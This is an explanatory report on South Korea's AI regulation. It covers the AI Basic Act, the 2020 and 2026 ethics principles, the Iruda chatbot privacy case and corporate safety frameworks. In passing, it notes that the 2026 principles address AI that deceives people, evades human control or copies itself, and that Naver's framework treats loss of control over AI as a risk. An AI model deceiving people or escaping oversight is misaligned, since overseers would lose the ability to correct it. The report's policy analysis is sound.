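# How South Korea's AI ethics standards and AI Basic Act handle harm prevention

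## What South Korea's AI rules consist of and who applies them

South Korea regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through one general statute, the AI Basic Act. Many English texts call it the AI Framework Act, because its full title identifies it as a framework act for developing AI and laying a basis for trust in it. The National Assembly, the country's parliament, passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the European Union's AI Act, on which it was modeled, it covers every sector of the economy. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes it as the first law of that breadth to come fully into force anywhere. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is a participant in the debate over the Act, both as a critic of its design and as a member of the presidential council on AI.

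The Act's stated purpose is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life while strengthening national competitiveness, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The Act has more articles on industrial policy than on regulation. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's official list of articles (2026), Articles 13 to 26 cover training data, start-ups, data centres and similar topics, while Articles 31 to 36 cover companies' duties. The Act also applies to companies abroad whose activities affect the Korean market or Korean users. It excludes AI used only for defence or national security, according to Kang, who translated its main definitions for businesses.

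### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

The 2020 AI ethics standards are the oldest state instrument and the weakest. They are national principles for anyone who develops, supplies or uses AI, and no authority can fine anyone for ignoring them. The Act keeps this voluntary layer. Article 27 covers AI ethics principles, and Article 28 covers ethics committees that private organisations set up to regulate themselves.

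Company commitments are the charters, safety policies and public pledges that Korean AI companies have issued since 2018. Each company writes its own commitments and can change them. Customers and journalists may hold a company to its commitments, but the Act gives the government no power to enforce them.

Guidelines explain how to comply with the Act. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, lists five, covering transparency, safety, deciding whether a system is high-impact, the duties of companies that supply high-impact AI, and impact assessment. They do not bind courts, which could rule against a company that followed them or in favor of one that did not. They still matter because the ministry that issued them also decides whom to investigate.

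Ministerial notices, which rank above the guidelines, are formal publications in which a minister settles details that a statute leaves open. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) released two draft notices for comment, together with the guidelines. A notice's legal force depends on the article it implements. Under Article 32, on the safety of the largest systems, the minister determines how companies carry out their duties and report on them, so the notice completes a legal obligation. Under Article 34, on high-impact AI, the minister publishes detailed measures and "may recommend" that companies comply, so these measures are advisory, although the article's general duties are binding.

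The Enforcement Decree is binding law, although the National Assembly does not vote on it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026), the president signed it on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect. The Decree can fill in only the details the Act leaves to it, but the Act leaves many, and the government can change a threshold in the Decree faster than the National Assembly can amend a statute.

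The Act is the top layer of the rules, and its provision on very large AI systems shows how the layers fit together. Article 32 requires companies to manage the risks of systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but it does not state the amount, so a company cannot tell from the Act alone whether the duty applies to it. The Decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual calculations that a computer performs in training) and adds two further conditions. The notice covers how to comply, and the safety guideline explains the method.

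### Who applies the rules

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) can investigate companies, fine them, and order them to stop or correct a breach, but it cannot outlaw a use of AI that the Act permits or award damages to a victim. It also promotes the AI industry and funds the companies it regulates. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, describes a current grace period of at least a year in which MSIT generally holds back investigations and fines, except where serious harm such as loss of life has occurred.

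The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), Korea's data protection authority, can investigate and fine organisations that mishandle personal data, whether or not AI is involved. It does not enforce the AI Basic Act and has no power over AI harms that involve no personal data. The Personal Information Protection Act, which it enforces, already gives people rights of consent and information regarding AI under Article 37-2 (양, 2025, *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*).

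The National Human Rights Commission of Korea (NHRCK) can examine a bill or draft decree and publish recommendations, but neither parliament nor MSIT has to follow them. In 2023 it recommended deleting a clause that would have allowed AI products first and regulated them later. According to Park, this helped delay the whole bill.

The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy can adopt national plans and assign tasks to ministries. It cannot fine a company or change a statute, but Article 34 allows it to add to the measures that suppliers of high-impact AI must take. The council's plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), dates the council's launch to 8 September 2025. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* counts 99 tasks and 326 recommendations in that plan. One of the tasks directs MSIT to prepare amendments to the AI Basic Act, the law that established the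 council.

Members of parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). In November 2026 the council also adopted the principle that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. The main exception is defence and national security, which the Act does not cover. The council also wants fast legislation where misuse of AI actually endangers life, physical safety or basic rights and existing law does not adequately address it.

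### Three ways of dealing with harm

A rule can prevent harm beforehand by banning a practice or requiring a company to look for risks and reduce them before release. It can require a notice that an AI system is in use, or a label on an AI-generated image, so that people can judge what they are dealing with. It can also hold someone responsible after harm occurs, through an order, a fine or compensation.

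South Korea's AI Basic Act combines prevention, transparency and accountability after the fact. To prevent harm, it relies on risk management, human oversight and record-keeping for the systems it treats as risky. Unlike the EU law, it contains no bans. Article 35 adds an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights, but companies need only "endeavor" to carry one out, and Park notes that they face no order or fine if they don't. Article 31 requires advance notice of high-impact and generative AI and labels on generated output. To hold companies accountable afterwards, the Act provides for corrective orders and fines of up to 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars.

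Compensation is the least developed part of the Act. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported that a researcher from parliament's research service argued at a Seoul seminar that the Act deals too little with redress and damages. He wanted lawmakers to work out how existing liability law and insurance should connect to the Act. An earlier civil society report from APC (2025), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the Act's lack of bans, weak penalties and poor remedies for people harmed by AI.

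Redress also depends on people knowing that an AI system assessed them. A lawyer at the same seminar said that a rejected loan applicant who doesn't know this has little reason to challenge the system's score. The same applies to job applicants.

### The regulated classes and the people involved

What a company has to do depends partly on the kind of AI it supplies. The Act regulates three classes:

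- High-impact AI may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights and operates in an area that the Act lists, such as energy supply, medical devices, hiring or lending. Its suppliers carry most of the risk-management duties.
- Generative AI produces text, sound, pictures or video by imitating the data it learned from. Its suppliers mainly owe notices and labels.
- Frontier models are the most capable general AI models. The Act's own class for them, often called high-performance AI, rests partly on the amount of computation used in training, and suppliers must manage safety risks throughout the system's life and report to MSIT.

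The classes can overlap. A hiring tool that scores candidates and writes summaries of their interviews could be both high-impact and generative, and its supplier would then have both sets of duties.

A company's duties also depend on its role. In Kang's translation, a developer is someone who develops AI and provides it, and a deployer is someone who provides AI products or services using a developer's AI. Both are "AI business operators", and the duties in Articles 31 to 36 apply only to them. A user is a person or body that receives an AI product or service. An affected person is someone whose life, safety or rights the AI significantly affects, even if they never use it. Shin & Kim give Naver, the Korean search company, and OpenAI as examples of developers, and Wrtn, which offers a writing service built on AI models, as a deployer. Someone who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is a user.

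Roles are harder to assign than in those examples when a vendor builds a tool for scoring job applications, a firm buys it for its own recruitment, and an applicant gets a low score and is rejected. The vendor is a developer, and it is also a deployer if it sells the finished tool directly. If a reseller stands in between, the reseller is also a deployer. The applicant is an affected person. The firm's role is less clear.

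A firm that uses a vendor's AI tool for its own hiring would be a deployer in EU law, and most people would probably call it that. Under MSIT's guidelines, the firm is a user because it doesn't supply the AI to anyone else, as Park explains with a similar example. If the tool counts as high-impact AI, the vendor must therefore run a protection plan for the firm as its user and tell it in advance that the product uses AI, which the firm already knows. Neither the vendor nor the firm has to notify the job applicant under Article 31.

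Kang reports that the Act includes a general statement that affected persons, such as the applicant, should receive clear and meaningful explanations of the main criteria behind an AI decision. Under the guidelines, operators should also consider affected persons. But Park finds only one concrete provision for their benefit, the impact assessment, which companies may skip without penalty.

MSIT has defended its narrow reading as keeping obligations to the necessary minimum. At a January 2026 briefing, an MSIT official said that only those who provide AI products or services count as operators (Asia Business Daily, *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*). Jang Yeo-kyung, a digital rights advocate, considers the exemption of hospitals and companies that use AI the Act's biggest problem (interviewed the same month in 김 (2026), *‘영향받는 자’의 권리*). Park argues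 that the statutory phrase "by use of" fits a firm that uses AI better than it fits a developer or reseller, and that the hiring firm should be the deployer.

An organisation that builds its own system is harder still to place. A bank that builds its own loan-screening software could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and is therefore neither a developer nor a deployer. According to 김, the lawyer who raised this case at the November seminar said that the wording leaves room for this argument and needs to be fixed, but did not say that such a bank is exempt. The council has likewise told MSIT to make the Act protect the affected person instead of the user. A court could adopt Park's reading without waiting for an amendment. Until one does, companies will probably follow MSIT's reading, since MSIT is the authority they would have to answer to.

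### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- January 2018: Kakao, the company behind Korea's main messaging app, publishes an ethics charter for its algorithms.
- December 2019: a National AI Strategy puts a basic law on AI on the government's agenda.
- December 2020: the government adopts the 2020 AI ethics standards.
- July 2021: 23 members of the National Assembly introduce an early version of the AI law.
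- May 2024: the parliamentary term ends and the pending bill lapses.
- 26 December 2024: the new National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act. Promulgation follows on 21 January 2025.
- September 2025: the presidential council starts work, and MSIT releases the first draft of the Enforcement Decree.
- 22 January 2026: the Act and the Decree take effect, and the grace period begins.
- February 2026: the council finalises its action plan.
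- 21 July 2026: amendments on public purchasing of AI and on support for groups vulnerable to AI take effect, as noted in 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).
- 22 June to 3 August 2026: members of parliament file nine more amendment bills, by the count of 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.
- October 2026: an amendment passes that requires government-funded projects to share their AI training data through a public hub, according to 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*.
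- 6 November 2026: the council adopts its principles for AI legislation.
- December 2026: the grace period is still running, and January 2027 is the earliest it can end.

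## The 2020 ethics standards and the chatbot case that tested them

South Korea's government wrote its first national AI ethics standards in about eight months. The National AI Strategy of December 2019 had listed them among its main tasks, and in April 2020 MSIT set up a research group of AI and ethics specialists. According to MSIT's press release of 23 December 2020, which includes the full text of the standards, the group compared the leading Korean and foreign sets of AI principles, related them to work in moral philosophy and produced a draft. Academics, companies and civic groups then commented on the draft over three months. MSIT worked with the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state-funded policy institute, on the standards.

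The group could draw on several earlier documents. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, had adopted a recommendation on AI in May 2019, and MSIT says Korea played a leading part in it. The European Union also had its own ethics principles. In Korea, the Korea Communications Commission, which then regulated broadcasting, had published AI ethics principles with KISDI in November 2019, according to Shin & Kim's newsletter on the draft standards. Kakao's company charter was even older.

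MSIT published the draft standards on 27 November 2020 and held a hearing on 7 December. It presented the final version on 23 December at a plenary meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, an advisory body on technology policy. Parliament did not vote on the standards, which create no legal duty and so did not require its approval.

### The three principles and ten requirements

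The standards start from one supreme value, "humanity", and derive three basic principles from it:

- Human dignity: people have a worth that no machine can replace, and AI must not harm their lives or their mental or physical health.
- The public good of society: AI should serve the well-being of as many people as possible and remain accessible to vulnerable groups.
- The purposefulness of technology: AI is a tool for human life, so people should develop and use it for that purpose and by ethical means.

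Ten requirements put these principles into practice: human rights, privacy, diversity, prohibition of infringement, publicness, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. These are the English names that Asia Economy used for the draft. "Prohibition of infringement" is a literal translation, and "prohibition of harm" is clearer because the requirement is about harming people.

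All ten requirements apply to government, public bodies, developers, companies that supply AI products, and users. Most sentences in the Korean text describe what should happen to AI without specifying who should make it happen. This omission matters most in the five requirements that deal directly with harm.

**Prohibition of harm** has two parts. The first bans using AI for the purpose of harming people, directly or indirectly, so it covers only deliberate harm. Under the second, people should "endeavor" to prepare responses to the risks and bad consequences that AI may cause. A company whose product accidentally injures or insults people falls under the second part, which calls for effort but no particular result.

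The **Safety** requirement covers only effort. Those involved should try to prevent potential dangers throughout development and use, and to give users a way to control a system when it makes an obvious error or infringes someone's rights. Only a developer or supplier could build such a control, but the requirement does not assign the job to either. It also sets no test that a product must pass before release.

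The **accountability** requirement calls for an effort to limit damage by deciding in advance who is responsible. It is the only requirement that names separate roles, and responsibility must be clear among designers and developers, service providers, and users. The standards contain no rule for dividing responsibility among them and no provision for compensating a victim once fault is established.

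The **human rights** requirement is firmer. AI must respect the rights that all people hold equally, including those in international human rights law, and must not infringe their freedoms. But the requirement creates no legal claim for people whose rights an AI system infringes, so they would need to base a claim on another law.

**Privacy** obliges everyone involved to protect individuals' privacy at every stage and to try to minimise the misuse of personal information. Of the five, it was backed by the most developed law in 2020. Even without the standards, a company that ignored privacy would have risked an investigation by the PIPC under the Personal Information Protection Act.

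Three of the other requirements also became relevant within weeks. Under the diversity requirement, developers and users should minimise bias and discrimination based on traits such as sex, age, disability, race or religion. The data management requirement rules out using data for anything other than its intended purpose. The transparency requirement includes one concrete duty, to tell people in advance that a product or service uses AI and what risks this may involve.

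The standards set no consequences for ignoring any of the ten requirements. MSIT described them as a moral and self-regulatory norm rather than a binding law or guideline, in order to respect companies' autonomy, encourage the technology and stay flexible as it changed. The preamble adds that the standards should not restrict research or place unfair burdens on firms that seek a legitimate profit. There is no complaints body or reporting duty. The standards do not rank the requirements, and they recommend that the people affected discuss a compromise when two conflict. Shin & Kim still advised companies to pay attention to the standards because they set the direction for AI development across the country.

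### Iruda, December 2020 to April 2021

In the same week that MSIT presented the standards, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female college student. Many English reports call it Lee Luda. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to *South Korea*, an account of the case by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

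By early January users were complaining that Iruda made vulgar, racist and homophobic remarks and insulted disabled people. Kim (2021) reported in the Korea Times that the chatbot had also given out names, addresses and bank account numbers. These belonged to users of another Scatter Lab product, a dating advice app with 2.3 million downloads. They had submitted their conversations from the messaging app KakaoTalk to find out how a partner or crush felt about them. Scatter Lab had earlier advertised that its AI drew on 10 billion such messages. The company withdrew the chatbot in the second week of January, and the PIPC opened an investigation on 12 January.

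The investigation showed how the chatbot could reveal private messages. Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 users of two apps, Text At and Science of Love, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also built a database of about 100 million private messages written by women in their twenties, from which Iruda selected its replies. Iruda's users were therefore reading messages that real women had sent to other people. This probably also explains some of the abusive output, since people express prejudices in private messages.

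Scatter Lab argued that users had consented by logging in to the two apps, whose privacy policies listed "new service development" among the purposes of data collection. The PIPC rejected this argument. According to a 2021 case note by Kyuhong Park, a lawyer at Shin & Kim, the PIPC reasoned that people seeking relationship advice could not have foreseen from those words that their conversations would go into a chatbot that talks to strangers, which put them at risk of damage they could not predict.

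The PIPC also found that Scatter Lab had published personal information on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From October 2019 to January 2021, the company's AI models were available there with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. These contained 22 first names, 34 district or neighbourhood names, and details of people's sex and their relationship with the person they were messaging. The Personal Information Protection Act bars anyone sharing pseudonymised data from including information that could identify an individual. The case also covered more than 200,000 children under 14, whose data the company had collected without parental consent because its services did not check users' ages.

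On 28 April 2021 the PIPC found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about 92,900 US dollars. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks this down into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and an administrative fine of 47.8 million. The PIPC also issued corrective orders, about 100 days after the investigation began, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. It was the first time the PIPC had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The penalty comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users.

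The 2020 standards named nearly every harm in this case, but the Personal Information Protection Act supplied all of the punishment.

| What happened | Requirement in the 2020 standards | Legal consequence in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages used for a chatbot without valid consent | Privacy, data management | Breach of the data protection law |
| Identifying details published on GitHub | Privacy, data management | Breach of the data protection law |
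| Children's data collected without parental consent | Privacy, human rights | Breach of the data protection law |
| Racist, homophobic and ableist replies | Diversity, human rights, prohibition of harm | None |

The last row matters most because none of the penalty was for the abusive replies that started the scandal. Korea had no general anti-discrimination act in 2021, and the PIPC has no power over an insult that reveals nobody's personal data. If Scatter Lab had obtained proper consent and removed the identifying details, it could have run the same offensive chatbot without breaking the law that the PIPC enforces. The AI Basic Act does not clearly close this gap, because its duties for generative AI mainly require notices and labels.

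Four years later, on 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab in a civil suit to pay plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each (roughly 290 dollars) in compensation. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the company's defences that it had pseudonymised the data well enough and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, which needs no consent. MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* reported that Scatter Lab has appealed.

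Companies also had a reasonable complaint about the decision. Kyuhong Park pointed out that finding and removing every personal detail from billions of lines of free text is very hard, and that a firm cannot easily tell how much removal is enough. He thought the law should spare companies that miss something without intent or gross negligence, and he called for careful legislation on the use of such data. His argument has some force for the stray place names on GitHub, but much less for a company that made no attempt to remove the names and phone numbers.

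### Checklists, certificates and human rights guidelines

MSIT had promised from the start to make the standards usable, with checklists for developers, suppliers and users, and courses on AI ethics. This work became more urgent after the Iruda case. In May 2021 the government adopted a strategy for trustworthy AI, which *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes as the follow-up to the standards.

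The strategy led to three tools, which officials presented in draft form in November 2021, according to Asia Economy's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*. A self-checklist turned the three principles and ten requirements into questions for organisations to ask themselves. A development guidebook covered engineering, and an introductory text was meant for teaching AI ethics. MSIT issued working versions of the checklist and guidebook in 2022. The PIPC had meanwhile produced its own checklist on personal data in AI services and offered to advise companies on site. For a start-up in Scatter Lab's position, the PIPC's checklist was more pressing than MSIT's because failing it could indicate a breach of the law.

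The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), the standards body that worked on the guidebook with MSIT, later added a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI. TTA examines the products of companies that apply, which adds an outside check that a checklist lacks, but a firm with a weak product can choose not to apply. The AI Basic Act keeps certification voluntary. Under Article 30, the government supports certification, suppliers of high-impact AI should try to obtain it beforehand, and public bodies should give priority to certified products. The priority for certified products may matter most in practice, since it gives companies that sell to the state a commercial reason to apply.

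In May 2022 the NHRCK published human rights guidelines on developing and using AI and recommended that the prime minister and the relevant ministers apply them. Like the 2020 standards, the guidelines covered explanation, self-determination and discrimination. They also called for human rights impact assessments and for regulation that becomes stricter as the risk rises, neither of which is in the 2020 text. Both later appeared in the AI Basic Act in some form, but the NHRCK first had to argue for them again in its comments on the AI bills.

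There is little evidence that companies changed their practices as a result. MSIT, KISDI and TTA ran forums where firms shared their experiences. Alchera and Luiten Technologies attended one in August 2022 on the lessons of Iruda, according to Cha's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*, but attendance shows little more than interest. Public bodies' responses are easier to trace because they publish their own rules. For instance, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety issued six AI ethics principles for the public sector in November 2025, according to Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025).

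The 2020 standards invited each sector to develop more detailed rules, and by 2026 ministries and agencies had accumulated so many that people could no longer tell how they related to each other. Digital Today reported this confusion as one reason MSIT decided to write a new national text.

### Article 27 and the principles of August 2026

Article 27 of the AI Basic Act is the legal basis for the new text. It allows the government to issue and publish AI ethics principles, which are voluntary, and lists what they should cover: safety and reliability, so that AI does not harm people's lives, bodies or mental health; access for everyone to AI products and services; and AI's contribution to human life and prosperity. MSIT must then draw up a plan for putting the principles into practice, and publicise and teach it. When another ministry or a local government writes its own AI ethics rules, MSIT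 may comment on whether they fit the national ones.

MSIT and KISDI used this power in 2026. A nine-member advisory committee and an eight-member drafting group worked from December 2025 to April 2026, and a first draft followed on 28 May, with six principles but no separate one on accountability. MSIT added one after receiving 116 written opinions, according to 최's (2026) report on the August debate over the second draft, *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) counts 153 opinions by the time a meeting of science and technology ministers approved the final version. The Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles, dated 21 August 2026, consist of three values (human dignity, the common good and sustainability) and seven principles (human-centeredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and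 transparency).

These principles have replaced the 2020 standards in practice. They rest on Article 27, apply to all sectors and take over the 2020 standards' role as the basis for every sector's own rules. *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* (정, 2026) describes them as succeeding the 2020 standards. They contain no clause repealing the older document, but a voluntary document needs no formal repeal, and there seems to be little reason to still consult it.

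The new text is much more specific about harm than the old one. Its safety principle adds property damage, misuse and outside attacks to injury and ill health. The explanatory notes also cover AI that worsens cyberattacks or biological risks, deceives people, evades human control or copies itself. Under the new text, suppliers should design their systems so that nobody can use them to make sexual images of people without consent. Each principle has separate lists of tasks for suppliers, for users, and for government and society, which largely fixes the old text's failure to specify who should act.

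The biggest change is in accountability. When something goes wrong, those involved should establish who was responsible and see that the victim receives effective relief, and suppliers should set up a procedure through which people can quickly request it. The 2020 standards had nothing comparable. At the August debate, an organiser from the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy had pressed for stronger redress and for affected people to receive notice, take part in decisions and be able to object. 김미정 (2026) covered the debate for ZDNet Korea in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개*.

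The voluntary 2026 principles go further than the Act in informing people affected by AI. Under MSIT's reading of the Act, nobody has to tell a job applicant that an AI tool scored them. Under the principles, suppliers should make sure that both users and affected persons know about the AI, and should offer a way to request an explanation or the information needed for a review. But the applicant cannot enforce the principles, and according to their notes, they should not be read as creating new duties.

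The National Research Foundation, Korea's main research funder, issued seven AI principles of its own on 7 September 2026, two weeks after MSIT's announcement, based on the new text's national values and principles, according to 박 (2026), in *NRF, 연구관리 행정 업무에 적용할 7개 AI 윤리원칙 제시*. MSIT plans an explanatory guide and self-checklists for companies, much as it did in 2020.

### Whether principles without sanctions change anything

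In January 2021, while the PIPC was still investigating Iruda, four Korean civic groups argued that society could not rely on companies' goodwill and needed "realistic and clear legal norms", as quoted by Asia Economy. Choi, in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*, names the groups as Minbyun, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the Progress Network Center and the Information Rights Research Institute. Critics made the same point about the 2026 principles. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, said "there are no sanctions for not following them", according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*. An unnamed industry official told Lee that companies have to do these things anyway and that the principles have little practical effect.

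Iruda supports this objection less than it first appears to. Scatter Lab had collected its data and built its chatbot before the standards existed, so the case cannot show whether a company that had read them would have behaved differently. It does show that an authority investigated the harm covered by a statute and imposed a penalty within four months, while the remedy for harm covered only by the standards was public anger and the company's own decision to withdraw the product.

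The standards can be defended as a first step whose value lies in the law they prepared. The wording of the two texts supports this. The three subjects that Article 27 lists for ethics principles correspond closely to the three principles of 2020: no harm to life or to physical and mental health, access for all, and AI for human life and prosperity. Article 31 makes the advance notice called for in the standards' transparency requirement a legal duty. The standards also separated developers, service providers and users, as the Act does, although the Act defines the roles differently.

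Still, the Act's resemblance to the 2020 standards is weak evidence that the standards shaped it. The drafters also had the EU law to draw on, which contains risk management, human oversight and notices too. The Iruda scandal gave politicians another reason to legislate, and members of parliament introduced an early version of the AI law six months after it. The standards probably supplied some of the vocabulary and made the general aims uncontroversial. They are less likely to be the source of the Act's thresholds, orders and fines, since the 2020 text contains nothing similar.

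MSIT officials disagree about whether voluntary principles should prepare the way for law or take its place. Kim Kyung-man, who ran the division behind the 2020 standards and now heads the ministry's AI policy office, said at the August 2026 debate that society needs to agree on minimum standards before it makes laws. Choi Woo-seok, the official in charge of AI safety and trust, argued there that no further regulation will be necessary if people follow the principles properly. Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026) reported both remarks.

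Kakao evidently expects the voluntary principles to shape later law. Its head of AI safety, Kim Kyung-hoon, welcomed a national standard but objected to including the disclosure of training data, because parliament had not settled that question and the principles could influence its decision. The final text kept a version of the idea in its notes for suppliers, which say they should disclose the sources of copyrighted and other protected material and how they used it. Experience since 2020 suggests that Kakao is right to worry, because a statute followed Korea's first voluntary principles four years later. If the pattern holds, the principle on redress may be the next to influence legislation, since it now goes further than anything in the Act.

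## What Korean AI companies promised, 2018 to 2026

Kakao published a charter for its algorithms in January 2018, almost three years before the government adopted the 2020 AI ethics standards. In the charter's five original clauses, Kakao promised to keep algorithm development within society's ethical norms, avoid biased results, collect training data ethically, protect algorithms from manipulation, and explain them to users. Kakao's *AI Ethics* limits the last promise, requiring explanations only "to the extent that it does not compromise corporate competitiveness".

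Kakao then added clauses on inclusion (2019), children and young people (2020) and privacy (2022). In July 2022 it created a technology ethics committee for the whole group, which turned the charter into group-wide principles in March 2023. There are now ten principles, including one on user agency, under which Kakao should prevent uses of AI that make people too dependent on the technology.

Naver followed with AI ethics principles in 2021 and a year later added a consultation process for checking its services against them. LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, announced principles in 2022 under five headings: humanity, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency. Samsung Electronics' principles are fairness, transparency and accountability. These lists resemble each other and the 2020 standards. Employees could learn from them what to care about, but could not use them to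 determine whether a particular product was safe enough to release.

Kakao tried to turn its principles into a procedure in October 2024 with the Kakao AI Safety Initiative. Staff identify, assess and respond to risks, repeating the cycle from a system's design through its updates. Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* separates technical risks, which come from the AI, from ethical risks, which come from people. An AI safety team, the committee for company-wide risk management and the highest decision-making body review the risks in turn, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI*. Kakao's public description gives the order of these steps but no test score or finding that would keep a product off the market.

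### The commitments made in Seoul

Companies made more demanding promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. On its opening day, the British and Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including two from Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by the AI evaluation group METR. None of the four was Korean, so LG, Kakao, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage never made these promises.

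Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, shows what the framework should contain:

- The company assesses risks before it releases a model and, where appropriate, before and during training.
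- It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.
- It describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one.
- If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company does not develop or release the model at all.

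Signatories also promised to assign responsibility internally, report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models. They may change their approach but should publish the change and their reasons.

The commitments are voluntary and cover only "frontier AI", which the text defines as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This narrow scope is a particular weakness in Korea, because a company whose models trail the leaders can argue that it has nothing to assess yet. Still, the promise to publish a framework was clear and had a deadline, so outsiders can check who kept it.

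METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* index lists Naver among twelve companies that have published such a policy. It mentions Samsung separately, as the publisher of an "on-device AI Safety Framework", alongside companies that have not published a framework for severe risks. METR says that listing a document is not an endorsement.

Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Its evaluators plan a test, analyse the threats, run public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and attack the model in an isolated environment. They then plan a second assessment to confirm that the developers have fixed the problems found, for instance by retraining the model or choosing a safer one. This procedure is sensible for consumer devices such as phones and refrigerators, but Samsung names no catastrophic risk, sets no threshold, and gives no condition under which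 it would abandon a model.

In *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, Samsung calls what it joined in Seoul the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" and counts the release of its framework as fulfilling it. But the framework omits the central element of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung also signed.

### Naver's 2024 framework, step by step

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit and well before the deadline. The framework names two risks: loss of control, which the company defines as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, such as using AI to develop biochemical weapons.

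How often Naver assesses a model for loss-of-control risk depends on the model's level of technology. Older "hyperscale" models need no regular assessment. Naver aims to assess frontier models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. It leaves the schedule for future systems open until their capabilities are clearer.

Naver does not say how to measure performance under the sixfold rule or which starting point to use for the comparison. It suggests the amount of computing used in training as an indicator. On that reading, a model trained with six times the computing of its predecessor would need an early assessment. The rule sets only when Naver checks for danger, not what it would have to find to conclude that a model was too dangerous.

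For misuse, Naver asks whether a system has a general or a special purpose and how much it needs safeguards. The answers lead to one of four outcomes:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Release it and monitor it | Withhold it until safeguards reduce the risk |
| **Special purpose** | Open it only to authorised users | Do not release it |

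A general chatbot that could help someone make a biochemical weapon would belong in the top right cell. Naver would restrict that ability and release the chatbot only once the restriction worked. A system that was built for such a special use and needed strong safeguards would belong in the bottom right cell, and Naver would not release it.

Naver's Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss possible risks, a risk management working group chooses which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. This leaves the decision to directors rather than the people whose launch is at stake. However, the directors see only what the working group passes on, and all three bodies belong to Naver.

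The 2024 framework included a condition for withholding a release, but it was not measurable, since whether the need for safeguards is "high" is a matter of judgement. It included no condition for halting development. The four outcomes also applied only to misuse. The framework did not specify what the board should do if a quarterly assessment found signs that a model might escape human control, the graver of the two risks.

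### What Naver changed in July 2026

Naver replaced this framework on 7 July 2026 with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which concerns services more than models. The new version defines nine categories of risk by pairing each of three groups that AI might harm (users, other members of society, and the businesses and others in the "AI service ecosystem") with each of three things to protect (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination).

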